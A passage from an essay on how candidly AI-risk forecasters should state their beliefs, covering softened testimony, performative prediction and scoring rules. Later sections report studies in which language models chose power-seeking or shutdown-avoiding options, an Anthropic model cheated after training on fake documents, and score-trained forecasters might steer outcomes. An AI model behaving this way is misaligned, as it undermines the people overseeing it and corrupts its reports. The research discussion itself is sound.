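Forecasters can hide much of what they believe without writing a scenario. Suppose that Fiona, an invented AI researcher, thinks there is a 30% chance that by 2040 AI will kill most people or take power from them for good. Legislators have asked her to testify about the dangers of AI. She worries that 30% will sound absurd to some of them and hopeless to others, and she could soften her testimony in at least five ways:

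| Departure from candour | What Fiona does | What legislators learn about her view |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing emphasis | Gives the 30% figure once, then talks mostly about AI-designed bioweapons, which also worry her | Her real estimate, if they are paying attention |
| Staying silent | Talks only about bioweapons, and nobody asks about an AI takeover | Nothing |
| Letting a false impression stand | Says nothing when the chair thanks her for confirming that criminals misusing AI are the only serious danger | That she doesn't take a takeover seriously |
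| Shading a number | Says 5% when asked for her estimate | That she is slightly worried |
| Lying | Says that AI could never take over | That she isn't worried at all |

The list runs from the most candid option to the least. In the first, Fiona states every belief that would change her audience's conclusion, although a distracted legislator could miss the number. Silence is harder to judge because its effect depends on what the audience expects. The philosopher Stephen John argues in *Scientific deceit* (2018) that a scientist's silence deceives when listeners will take it to mean something the evidence doesn't support. Nobody would conclude anything from Fiona's failure to mention a takeover at a hearing about bioweapons, but at a hearing about the dangers of AI in general, legislators would assume that she had named the biggest ones.

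Fiona's 5% is also strictly a lie, because she presents it as her own estimate. It comes before the flat denial because it still gives legislators some warning. Also, no sharp line separates shading from honest vagueness. Someone who believes 30% today might say 25% tomorrow without meaning to mislead, but would never say 5%.

Being less candid doesn't always do more harm. If the legislators initially thought the risk was 0.1%, a false forecast of 5% would bring them closer to Fiona's view than silence would.

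John argues that when scientists address the public, misleading them with true statements is no less bad than lying. Many people think it is less bad because the listener shares the blame for jumping to a conclusion, but John replies that listeners who know much less than the speaker can't tell what has been left out. He imagines an epidemiologist who says on the radio, on three successive mornings, that one study of a vaccine found no side effects, that a second found none, and that no known mechanism would cause any. All three statements are true, but she never mentions that animal studies did find side effects.

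Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, wrote in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023) that hiding beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people "is lying", whatever the speaker intends. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour accepted that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer who asks where your friend is, but called for extremely high standards when the subject is human extinction.

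Several readers objected that this stretches the word "lying". One had talked to people in AI policy and thought many of them behaved like Fiona in the second row, campaigning against AI-designed bioweapons, which they did fear, and keeping quiet about AI takeover, which they feared more. The reader didn't consider this lying, but would call it a lie if they understated the risk when asked directly.

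Even that line is hard to apply. Other readers brought up a 2023 Senate hearing at which Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, about catastrophic risks from AI, and Matheny said he didn't know. The readers were all guessing at what he believed. One said his answer would count as a lie by the proposed standard, another called it hiding, and a third pointed out that Peters had ended by asking about timing, which Matheny may really have been unsure about.

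Calling all five departures lies would also hide a practical difference. Legislators can overcome a witness's silence by asking a direct question, but that won't help if the witness is willing to give a false answer.

### The argument for softening

Leahy and Alfour kept hearing the same reasoning from people who worry about AI. Stopping AGI development would be best but can't happen, so they should campaign for something feasible, and saying anything too extreme would cost them the credibility they need for that. For Fiona's number, the argument needs three premises:

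1. Legislators will dismiss a frank forecast, or despair.
2. A milder forecast will persuade them to do something useful.
3. The good that this does outweighs the wrong of deceiving them.

### Would a frank forecast fail?

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, who leads the institute, disputes the first premise. He describes a dinner where he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what really worried them. The boldest answer was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a much bigger worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting in as little as three years.

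Soares's main evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before publication they asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. Soares concedes that his wider evidence is "filtered in some ways". Few of the celebrities they cold-emailed replied, and most AI professionals and elected officials declined to comment. Nearly everyone with a distant personal connection to them responded warmly, but Soares and Yudkowsky gave up on keeping a full record of whom they had asked.

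Five out of seven is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. Even if the seven had been chosen at random from their profession, the true share could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. Praising a book is also easier than voting for a law. Some members of Congress praised this one in private, but none of them would endorse it in public, so legislators who accept the message may still expect voters to reject it. Soares was also promoting the book, and the essay asks readers to preorder it. Still, the response shows that some serious people will listen to a much more frightening forecast than Fiona's.

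Stating a lower probability may not win over skeptics, because a legislator who finds the idea of an AI takeover ridiculous will still find it ridiculous at 5%.

Doctors have long feared that bad news would cause despair. *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (Moore, 2018) describes a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients that they had cancer. Their reasons included a fear of suicides, for which they had no good evidence, and a feeling that treatment was futile. When other researchers repeated the survey in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell patients. Fiona could be making the same mistake as the earlier doctors, who relied on their own guesses about what people could bear. Unlike many of those patients, her legislators also have the power to reduce the danger.

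### Would a milder forecast achieve more?

Fiona's number also tells legislators how much they need to do. Suppose that they could pass a reporting rule that would cut the risk by a tenth, from 30% to 27%, or a strict licensing system that would halve it to 15%. If they think the risk is only 5%, they may decide that licensing isn't worth the cost. Say that a frank forecast has a 40% chance of winning the licensing system and otherwise achieves nothing, while a softened forecast has an 80% chance of winning the reporting rule. The expected reductions in risk are then:

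Frank: 0.4 × 15 = 6 percentage points

Softened: 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 percentage points

The softened forecast is twice as likely to work but does less than half as much good. It would do more expected good only if the frank forecast had less than a 16% chance of success. Someone who is sure that legislators will never pass a licensing system could still reasonably prefer the softened forecast, so the second premise depends on political judgement.

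Such judgements are hard to check. In 2024 California's legislature weakened and then passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares had advised some of the bill's drafters to say explicitly that AI could cause extinction and to include rules strong enough to prevent that. He describes the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports. One of the drafters, a friend of his, took the veto as evidence that his advice was wrong, reasoning that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have become law.

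Soares drew the opposite conclusion. Senator Ted Cruz had said that AI regulation would set America behind China, and J.D. Vance had said that it would protect big companies from new competitors. Soares took these remarks to show that politicians saw the bill as ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. He thought the bill gave them little reason to see it differently, because people who believed that everyone might die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. He thinks listeners notice such mismatches and find them "fishy".

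The veto can't settle the argument because both theories can explain it, as Soares admits. A much blunter bill and a much milder one would have been better tests, but the legislature voted on neither that year. Newsom's explanation doesn't clearly support either side. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

Soares and the drafter may also have wanted different things. Soares recalls saying at the time that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate, though he admits this could be hindsight. When the book's endorsements arrived in 2025, the drafter told him they were "slightly breaking" the drafter's model of what politicians would accept. But the drafter wasn't sure that SB 1047 should have been blunter, since an approach that works in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

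### Does the gain outweigh the deception?

In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that scientists must tell the whole truth, including all their doubts, but are also human beings who want to make the world better. He said they need media coverage to win public support, so they have to offer "scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. Schneider called this a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist must decide on the right balance "between being effective and being honest". His next sentence was "I hope that means being both", but critics have often left it out and presented him as recommending dishonesty. He later suggested combining short, vivid statements with longer works that explain the uncertainties.

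The geographer Mike Hulme, in *We Need Scientific Dissidents Now More Than Ever*, complains that this bind has led some philosophers to defend something like Plato's noble lie. In the *Republic*, Socrates proposes telling citizens that they all grew inside the earth, and that a god mixed gold, silver, or iron and bronze into their souls to mark them as rulers, soldiers or workers. He hopes the story will make them love their city and accept their places in it. Plato lets the rulers of his ideal city tell such lies because they are wise enough to know what is good for everyone. Fiona would have to claim similar wisdom about AI policy, and the poor record of AI forecasters gives her little basis for it. In a democracy, she would also be deceiving the people who are supposed to rule.

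Hulme's example comes from the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher, who imagines a climate scientist whose new finding seems to undermine a model of sea-level rise. She expects further research to explain the problem away, so she delays publication to avoid helping climate sceptics. A junior colleague leaks the finding, and the media accuse her of a cover-up. Kitcher thinks she was right to wait. Hulme calls that view dangerous, because it justifies suppressing findings to protect a cause. Even if Kitcher is right, his example gives Fiona little justification, because the scientist held back a result that she expected to mislead people, while Fiona would be hiding what she thinks is true.

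The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a test of publicity in her book *Lying* (1978). People who want to deceive others should ask whether they could defend the deception openly to reasonable people, including those they plan to deceive. Fiona could announce that she will concentrate on bioweapons because the bill deals with them, or that she would rather not give a number, and her testimony would be just as effective. But she couldn't announce that she will say 5% because legislators can't cope with 30%. They would resent it and would have learned the real figure. Moore makes a similar practical point about experts who hide complications for the public's benefit, a strategy that "has no chance of working if you tell the audience". Some deceptions pass Bok's test. Voters can approve unmarked police cars, for example, and the cars will still catch speeding drivers.

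Deception also becomes riskier as more people join in. If ten experts soften their numbers, and each has an independent 10% chance of exposure, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that the public catches at least one. People would then have reason to doubt the others, and honest experts as well. Trust may suffer even if no one is caught. According to Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026), it begins to erode when people suspect that someone is withholding information for their own good.

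Softening a forecast can do harm even if nobody finds out, because it makes candid people look extreme. If Fiona and nine colleagues all believe the risk is 30% but nine of them say 5%, the one who says 30% looks like a crank. Leahy and Alfour said this had happened to them. In 2023 many AI safety researchers supported "responsible scaling policies", under which companies promise to pause if their models become too dangerous to handle. Leahy and Alfour thought many of these researchers privately believed all AGI development should stop. Because the researchers didn't say so, people kept telling Leahy and Alfour that they were in the minority even among people worried about AI.

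They accused Paul Christiano of the "loudest silence". He answered that he had never hidden his views and had often said that slower, coordinated development would reduce the risk. His estimates were public. That October, a campaign group whose director also worked at Conjecture sent a truck around London's Parliament Square playing a video in which Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover and a 50% chance of doom overall.

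Another researcher used rough numbers to show that someone could fear AI and still sincerely prefer regulation to a simple pause. The researcher put the risk of doom at 35%. That fell to 25% if the American government paused the training of larger models in 2024, and to 5% if the government set up a good regulator. So some of the people whom Leahy and Alfour accused of hiding their beliefs may simply have disagreed with them about policy.

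Dario Amodei has made a different case for candour, that AI companies owe it to the public. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He said that the technology's producers have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming", and that companies and governments should stop "sugar-coating" it.

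This argument doesn't depend on candour being effective. A company that creates a risk, and knows about unreleased AI models, owes people a warning so that they can prepare, even if it frightens them. The same reasoning would apply to the risk of extinction. Amodei's warning about jobs wasn't fully candid, though, because workers can't tell from "could" how likely he thought the losses were.

### Candour and confidence

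A forecaster can be candid without sounding certain. Soares says that by "courage" he means the content of a message, and he accepts that an arrogant tone can annoy people. But he also advises speakers to treat extinction by AI as "an obvious serious threat", because listeners notice when someone seems ashamed of a belief. Another AI safety researcher objected that the threat isn't obvious to people who have never considered it, and that they may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots.

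Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to fake certainty. He thinks insiders get so absorbed in whether the risk is 25% or 90% that they sound unsure about everything, including their shared belief that the companies are being reckless. His point is useful for people who hold that belief. But one researcher who took the 25% view couldn't honestly say that AI development "should stop" without adding details, because a badly planned halt could make things worse. The researcher compared such a call to that of Iranian leftists who demanded an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it.

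People should therefore express uncertainty where they have it and speak firmly about the rest. Fiona could tell the legislators that she puts the risk at about 30%, that colleagues she respects put it at 2%, that nobody can prove either figure, and that she would want strict licensing at either level of risk.

Wennerberg thinks AI researchers have trouble convincing the public partly because they sound too calm. Hubinger mentioned extinction casually, and Shlegeris surrounded a 20% estimate with dry qualifications. Most people would be terrified if they expected such a catastrophe, so they find it hard to believe that the researchers mean what they say. But patients believe surgeons who calmly discuss a 30% risk of death, because they expect surgeons to be calm and because surgeons' actions match their warnings. Hubinger's job may hurt his credibility more than his tone does, since he works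 for a company that builds the technology he fears.

### When openness damages trust

All these arguments assume that audiences can make good use of the truth. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, John argues that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, open or honest, because these supposed virtues can lead people to distrust trustworthy scientists.

Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, sets out John's reasoning that people who learn from scientists rely on two assumptions. The first is that scientific institutions are working properly, so that scientists make a claim because it meets scientific standards of evidence. The second is that claims meeting those standards deserve belief. Climate sceptics usually doubt the first assumption but accept the second.

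People judge scientific institutions against a false picture of science, in which researchers are always impartial and open-minded. In 2009 hackers published thousands of emails by climate scientists. One email mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline", and another discussed keeping rival papers out of a UN climate report. Some people thought they had found proof of a cover-up. Several inquiries found no fraud, but by then the emails had damaged trust in sound research. Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less* reports that people also trusted doctors less after a US law exposed doctors' financial ties to drug companies.

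John concludes that scientists may sometimes "well-lead" the public, which means hiding complications or giving falsely precise figures to help people believe something true and well supported. The economist Dani Rodrik, whom Moore quotes, says that economists already do something similar. They disagree in seminars about the effects of trade agreements but hide their doubts in public so as not to give "ammunition to the barbarians".

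Fiona could face the same problem. Legislators who believe that real scientists agree with each other and calculate their figures might ignore the whole field if they hear that she says 30%, her colleagues say 2%, and nobody can prove either figure.

Still, John's argument doesn't justify saying 5%. Scientists who well-lead people guide them towards well-established claims. Climate science has many of these, but nobody has established the probability of an AI catastrophe, so a false 5% can't lead people towards an accepted truth. Fiona's 5% would also clearly break John's proposed ban on "wishful speaking", which is making a claim that isn't well established because of the benefits one expects if people believe it.

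John's view also limits how Fiona can present her 30%. In his example, a scientist believes that climate change is worse than feared, but the evidence hasn't yet passed peer review. If the field requires peer review, the scientist shouldn't make the claim as a scientist, however sincere she is. By the same standard, Fiona can't present 30% as a scientific finding. She can present it as her own judgement, which is what legislators want when they ask a witness for an estimate. If she is speaking for a panel of experts whose median is 5%, she can report that figure, provided she says whose it is.

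Other philosophers reject John's argument even for climate science. Figdor, a former journalist, argues that it ignores competition. People compare scientists with news channels, campaigners and social media, and may trust those more. Scientists can no longer count on the public's deference, and openness is a way to earn it back because it treats people with respect. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects John's position as paternalistic. Bangor University's article says openness can reduce trust but calls the noble lie a "fake solution", because the truth usually comes out. It recommends teaching people how science really works. That would take years, though, and John worries about the harm in the meantime.

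Moore points out that well-leading only works on people who already trust the experts, and is likely to backfire on those who don't. AI companies can hardly rely on such trust after Coxon accused their executives of hiding their fears. Moore also notes that most people don't judge experts directly, but depend on others who have time to look closely, such as journalists, campaign groups and parliamentary inquiries. During the AIDS crisis, for example, the campaign group ACT UP learned enough to challenge how scientists ran drug trials. Legislators at a hearing also judge experts for the public. They can question Fiona at length, ask their staff to check her reasoning and hear from colleagues who disagree with her. They can't judge her forecast properly if she gives them a false number.

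### Exaggeration for a good cause

John imagines a shepherd who sees one wolf attacking the sheep. The shepherd shouts that there is a pack, because that will bring people running, and they save the flock. The scary scenarios that Schneider described could be exaggerations of the same kind.

Some people who would condemn Fiona for saying 5% may sympathise with the shepherd, because his lie made people more careful. But both must assume that people will ignore the truth, that the false version will move them to act, and that the result justifies deceiving them. Figdor objects that the shepherd is paternalistic, and the objection applies equally to Fiona. The shepherd has prevented the townspeople from deciding for themselves how much of their day to spend on one wolf. Exaggerating the danger of AI could likewise lead a country to give up medicines and other benefits that it would have chosen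 to keep if it had known the real estimate.

George, another invented researcher, thinks the risk from AI is 5% and fears that legislators will ignore a number that low. Suppose he says 15% to alarm them, and Fiona, who thinks the risk is 30%, says 15% to avoid alarming them. The legislators will think that two independent experts agree, even though Fiona's real estimate is six times George's.

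## What should a forecaster say when the forecast changes the outcome?

Fiona's testimony could change the risk it describes. Suppose she tells the legislators 30%, they believe her, and they pass the licensing system that halves the danger. The chance of a catastrophe is then 15%, so her figure was accurate when she gave it but became too high after the law passed. If she had foreseen their reaction, she could have said 15%, but then they might not have passed the law.

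In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described how a false belief can make itself come true. In his parable, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is sound until people start to believe it will fail. They rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2009) quotes him as defining it as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. A self-defeating forecast instead makes the predicted event less likely. For example, if a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

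Some economists concluded that nobody could forecast society accurately in public. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so become inaccurate.

### Forecasts that stay accurate after publication

Let q be the probability that a forecaster publishes, and f(q) the chance of the event once people have read it. The forecast is accurate after publication if

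q = f(q)

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that an accurate forecast exists whenever f is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the resulting probability jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain why with a drawing of a square. The forecast runs along the bottom, the resulting probability runs up the side, and the two are equal on the diagonal. The curve for f starts on the left edge at or above the diagonal and ends on the right edge at or below it, because a probability can't be less than zero or more than one. Since the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is accurate.

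Suppose a warning prompts precautions, so that publishing a forecast q makes the risk f(q) = 0.6 − 0.5q. Without a warning, the event has a 60% chance of happening, and each ten points added to the forecast lowers the risk by five. The forecast is accurate when q = 0.6 − 0.5q, which gives 40%. A forecaster who doesn't know f could still find this number by repeatedly revising the forecast to match the risk it produces. Publishing 60% makes people more careful, and the risk falls to 30%. Publishing 30% makes them less careful, and the risk rises to 45%. The next two revisions give 37.5% and 41.25%, and each miss is half the size of the one before.

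Other events respond suddenly. Suppose two countries will probably race to build superintelligence if people expect a race, and probably won't otherwise. The chance of a race is 10% if the published forecast is below 50%, and 90% if it is 50% or higher. Or suppose the opposite, that a forecast of 50% or more frightens the two governments into a treaty, while a lower one leaves them complacent. The table gives the chance of the event after each forecast:

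| Published forecast | Warning prompts precautions | Race starts if people expect it | Race starts unless people expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 10% | 90% |
| 40% | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| 60% | 30% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 15% | 90% | 10% |

A public forecast of an AI race can change how likely the race is. Suppose expecting a race helps start one, so that a forecast of 10% makes the chance 10% and a forecast of 90% makes it 90%. Both forecasts are then accurate, even though they disagree. If expecting a race helps prevent one instead, there may be no accurate forecast to give. This happens, for example, if any forecast below 50% makes a race 90% likely and any forecast of 50% or higher makes it 10% likely.

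Economists disagree about how often a public forecast has no correct version. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct version. But in the model of an economy that Jordan (1980) presented in *On the predictability of economic events*, a correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

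Even then, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who may choose partly at random can always make calibrated forecasts, however people react. In the last column of the table, the forecaster could toss a coin each time to decide whether to publish 49% or 51%. A race would follow 90% of the 49% forecasts and 10% of the 51% forecasts, or half of them overall. Anyone who grouped them all as "about 50%" would find them perfectly calibrated, although each was about 40 points away from the true probability of a race once it was published.

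### When accuracy does not settle the matter

If a race starts only when people expect one, publishing a 90% chance of a race will probably lead to one, while publishing 10% probably won't. Either forecast would give the forecaster an equally good track record, so the reason to prefer one has to come from its consequences. A forecaster who chooses 10% to prevent a race is still being honest, because they will believe that number once it is published.

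This is a better argument for hopeful forecasts than any Fiona had for saying 5%, but it works only if the forecast sets people's expectations. If every newspaper is predicting a race, one hopeful forecaster won't bring the general expectation below 50%. The chance of a race stays at 90%, and the published 10% is false. Most forecasters have so little influence that f is nearly flat for them, so there is only one accurate number they can publish.

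The hopeful forecaster also has to be right about whether a low forecast lowers or raises the risk. If people reduce the danger by taking precautions, as in the first example, publishing 10% produces a risk of 55%. Someone who wants to spread hope will be tempted to assume that every danger works like the race.

Scores don't solve this problem. The earlier proof that the Brier score rewards honesty relied on the forecaster having no influence over the event. With influence, the expected score, where lower is better, becomes

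(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q))

The second term measures how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can now reduce it by making the event more predictable. For the warning with f(q) = 0.6 − 0.5q, the whole expression equals 2q² − 1.7q + 0.6, which is lowest at q = 42.5%. Reporting 42.5% brings the real chance down to 38.75%, so the forecaster gets the best score by exaggerating the risk slightly.

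In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues set out a framework for studying forecasts that affect their own targets, a field now called performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to score well, learning and steering. A video site that predicts what visitors will watch can learn what they like, or it can steer them by putting the predicted video at the top of the page, so that more of them watch it and the prediction comes true.

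*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which an accurate forecast exists but a different report scores better. In its main example, a newspaper publishes the chance of a bank run, and its readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. But with the paper's figures, the newspaper gets the best expected Brier score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes one about 95% likely. That score is 0.054, where lower is better, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10%, after which the bank would probably survive.

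For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can design scoring rules under which the best-scoring report is as close to accurate as they like. But these rules are impractical because they penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and no rule works when there are three or more possible outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and proposed a class of rules for yes-or-no forecasts that avoids this.

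Few public forecasters are paid by Brier score, but a reputation for being right creates the same incentive. In the race example, if expecting a race made it 95% likely rather than 90%, a forecaster would get the best expected score by predicting the race and so helping to start it. Oesterheld and colleagues also had in mind AI systems that people might train only to forecast. Such a system would learn to do whatever earned the best score, including steering the outcome.

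### Does forecasting a race help to start one?

In Astral Codex Ten's summary of AI 2027, China steals the leading American AI and stays nearly level with the United States, and an arms race follows. Soon after AI 2027 was published, Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, wrote that trying to predict AI accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Huang told Jessica Dai that the authors' credentials and smooth story made the events seem inevitable, and that the story gave readers little idea of where they could step in. A friend who worked in AI safety had found it depressing. Huang compared such forecasts to hype in venture capital, where excitement about a technology attracts the money that makes it succeed.

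Ngo makes a similar charge against AI 2040 and against safety advocates generally. He expects AI to cause so much political trouble at home that both governments will want to be careful. He thinks people who treat a race as the default make cooperation look naive, and compares them to the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly favoured a preemptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The superpowers avoided that war, but might not have if more people in power had shared von Neumann's expectations. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, complains that talk of AGI adds "a veneer of inevitability" to the debate and gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

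By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied online that he and his coauthors didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. He added that they would publish recommendations later, which would make more sense to people who knew where the world was heading by default. Huang thought that Kokotajlo underrated his influence and should have published the recommendations with the scenario. The scenario did reach powerful people, including Vice President Vance, who has said that he read it.

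Kokotajlo took the danger more seriously in an interview with Sun (2025), *forecasts vs. fiction*. He worried that AI companies would use AI 2027 to raise money, and would cite its account of China to justify cutting corners on safety. But he argued that companies would find some other excuse without AI 2027, and that the benefits of warning the public were much greater. If a bus is heading for a cliff, he said, it would be silly to keep quiet in case the driver hits the accelerator.

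If AI 2027 has too little influence to speed the companies up, it may also have too little to make the public slow them down. Kokotajlo can answer with his claim that many people at the companies already expected something like the scenario, so it told them little, whereas most voters had never heard of the idea. That is plausible for the companies' researchers but less convincing for investors and government officials, who have the money and power to speed up a race and may not have expected one.

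A forecast's effect also depends on how much of it people take in. In AI 2027's race ending, the AI wipes out humanity, so neither country wins. Someone who believes the whole story has a strong reason not to race, but someone who remembers only that China is close behind has a reason to hurry. Nobody can rerun 2025 without AI 2027 to find out which reaction was stronger. But Huang's complaint about leverage holds either way, because readers have more reason to change the decisions that lead to a bad outcome if the forecast shows what those decisions are.

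### Do stories about hostile AI make AI hostile?

Forecasts might also affect AI without persuading people. Companies first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet (pretraining), then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant (post-training). If most of the text about AI describes deceit and takeovers, the model may learn that this is how an AI behaves, and behave that way when told it is an AI. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calls this self-fulfilling misalignment and has urged AI companies to test for it. Turner described it in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* as still "pretty hypothetical".

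*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test. It compared four models of the same size, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words), that differed mainly in their training text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI by replacing about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

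The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good option and a bad one that would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or pursue its own ends. They had Claude write the questions from texts about AI safety, including AI 2027. One question asks the model to design its successor, and to choose between making it follow the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations from about two thirds of the questions. The models chose the bad option this often:

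| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that bad stories do harm is weaker than the evidence that good ones help. Choosing the bad option 51% of the time is hard to distinguish from random guessing, which would choose it half the time, and the extra bad stories made no difference on questions they didn't cover. The filtered model behaved better than the ordinary one, but the filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as frightening stories, so the stories may not explain all of the difference.

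Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same post-training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad option 34% of the time on the covered questions, while the model with good stories chose it 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model with extra bad stories behaved better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct in post-training when the model has seen plenty of it. But when they added the bad stories only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm remained after post-training.

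These models were far smaller than the ones companies sell, and the researchers could afford only one training run of each. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well through a long task, and the leading companies use more elaborate post-training. The good stories slightly lowered average scores on tests of ability, by two to four percentage points.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, had already answered this worry in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It argued mainly that post-training matters much more than pretraining. It cited an Anthropic experiment in which Claude cheated more on a task after training on fake documents about Claude's cheating, but most of the effect disappeared after ordinary post-training. Tice and colleagues' results weaken this argument, because a gap of 25 percentage points remained after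 post-training in their models.

The group's other arguments are stronger. It called any one scenario "a drop in the ocean" of training text. A 30,000-word scenario is roughly 40,000 tokens, while Tice and colleagues used about 500 million tokens, equal to 12,500 such scenarios, even when they added their documents only late in training. Thousands of writers together could still have an effect, and a story that names a model might affect it more than one about AIs in general. The group argued that companies should clean their training data, because nobody could get the whole world to stop discussing the dangers of AI. Kokotajlo told Sun that if a company's AI would take over because it had read AI 2027, the company should remove the story from the training data but still not trust the AI. He compared such an AI to a moon rocket with raccoons living in the machinery, which nobody should board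 even after the raccoons are removed.

None of this justifies forecasters telling the public hopeful stories they don't believe. Many of the documents that improved the models described an AI that considered doing something harmful and decided against it. These documents weren't cheerful forecasts, and a company can add millions of them to its training data without anyone assuring voters that AI will behave well.

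Filtering would also leave people free to read whatever they like, but it worked less well than adding good examples, and it has other drawbacks. A model trained without text about AI deceiving people may be less useful to researchers trying to prevent such deception. Filters miss some material, some companies won't use them, and a model that can search the web may retrieve AI 2027 after training. Still, both methods let companies address the problem without misleading anyone, so the problem gives forecasters little reason to change what they publish.

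### Why a successful warning looks false

In the 1990s many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Experts warned that this "Year 2000 bug" might disrupt banks, power stations and telephone networks. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the warnings had been exaggerated. Engineers who had worked on the repairs replied that their work had prevented more serious problems.

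An example with two invented forecasters shows why the quiet new year couldn't settle the argument. Hana thought serious failures were 80% likely without repairs and 5% likely with them. Ivan thought they were 5% likely either way. Once the repairs were done, both gave a quiet new year a 95% chance, so the outcome favoured neither forecaster. But if Hana had published only the 80% figure, she would have looked badly wrong.

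Better evidence comes from places that made fewer repairs. Some countries spent much less than the United States and also had few serious failures. That counts against the most dire forecasts, although those countries depended less on computers and used some software that others had already fixed.

Hana's full view is a conditional forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows how such forecasts can avoid being self-defeating. In its simplified Covid example, a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. No single probability can then be accurate, just as with the race that starts unless people expect it. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is accurate whatever the government does.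 Climate scientists likewise forecast temperatures separately for several levels of emissions.

A conditional forecast works only if it affects the outcome entirely through its condition. If frightened people also choose to stay at home, cases will fall even without a distancing rule, and the no-rule forecast will be too high. Public caution had this effect in England during the Omicron wave. Some Covid forecasters instead forecast only a short time ahead, before new policies could make much difference. That is less useful for a danger that takes years to prevent.

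A conditional forecast would also answer part of Huang's objection to AI 2027. A forecaster who thinks that expectations drive the race could say, for example, that a race is 10% likely if most people expect restraint and 90% likely if most people expect a race. Both statements can be true, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose between a hopeful number and a frightening one, and readers can see that their own expectations help determine whether a race happens.

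As with Christiano's coin-flip estimate, though, people can test only the forecast for the branch that happens. Someone who wants a slowdown could therefore exaggerate the danger of a race, and if governments did slow down, that forecast would never be tested. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules don't generally ensure honest forecasts, even when the conditions are well chosen. They suggest, among other remedies, tying the forecaster's reward to how well the decision turns out for the person making it. Other researchers have suggested that decision-makers should sometimes choose at random, so that every branch has some chance of being tested. That could work for a company comparing two advertisements, but no government should decide at random whether to race for superintelligence.

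## Why do public forecasts drift from what forecasters believe?

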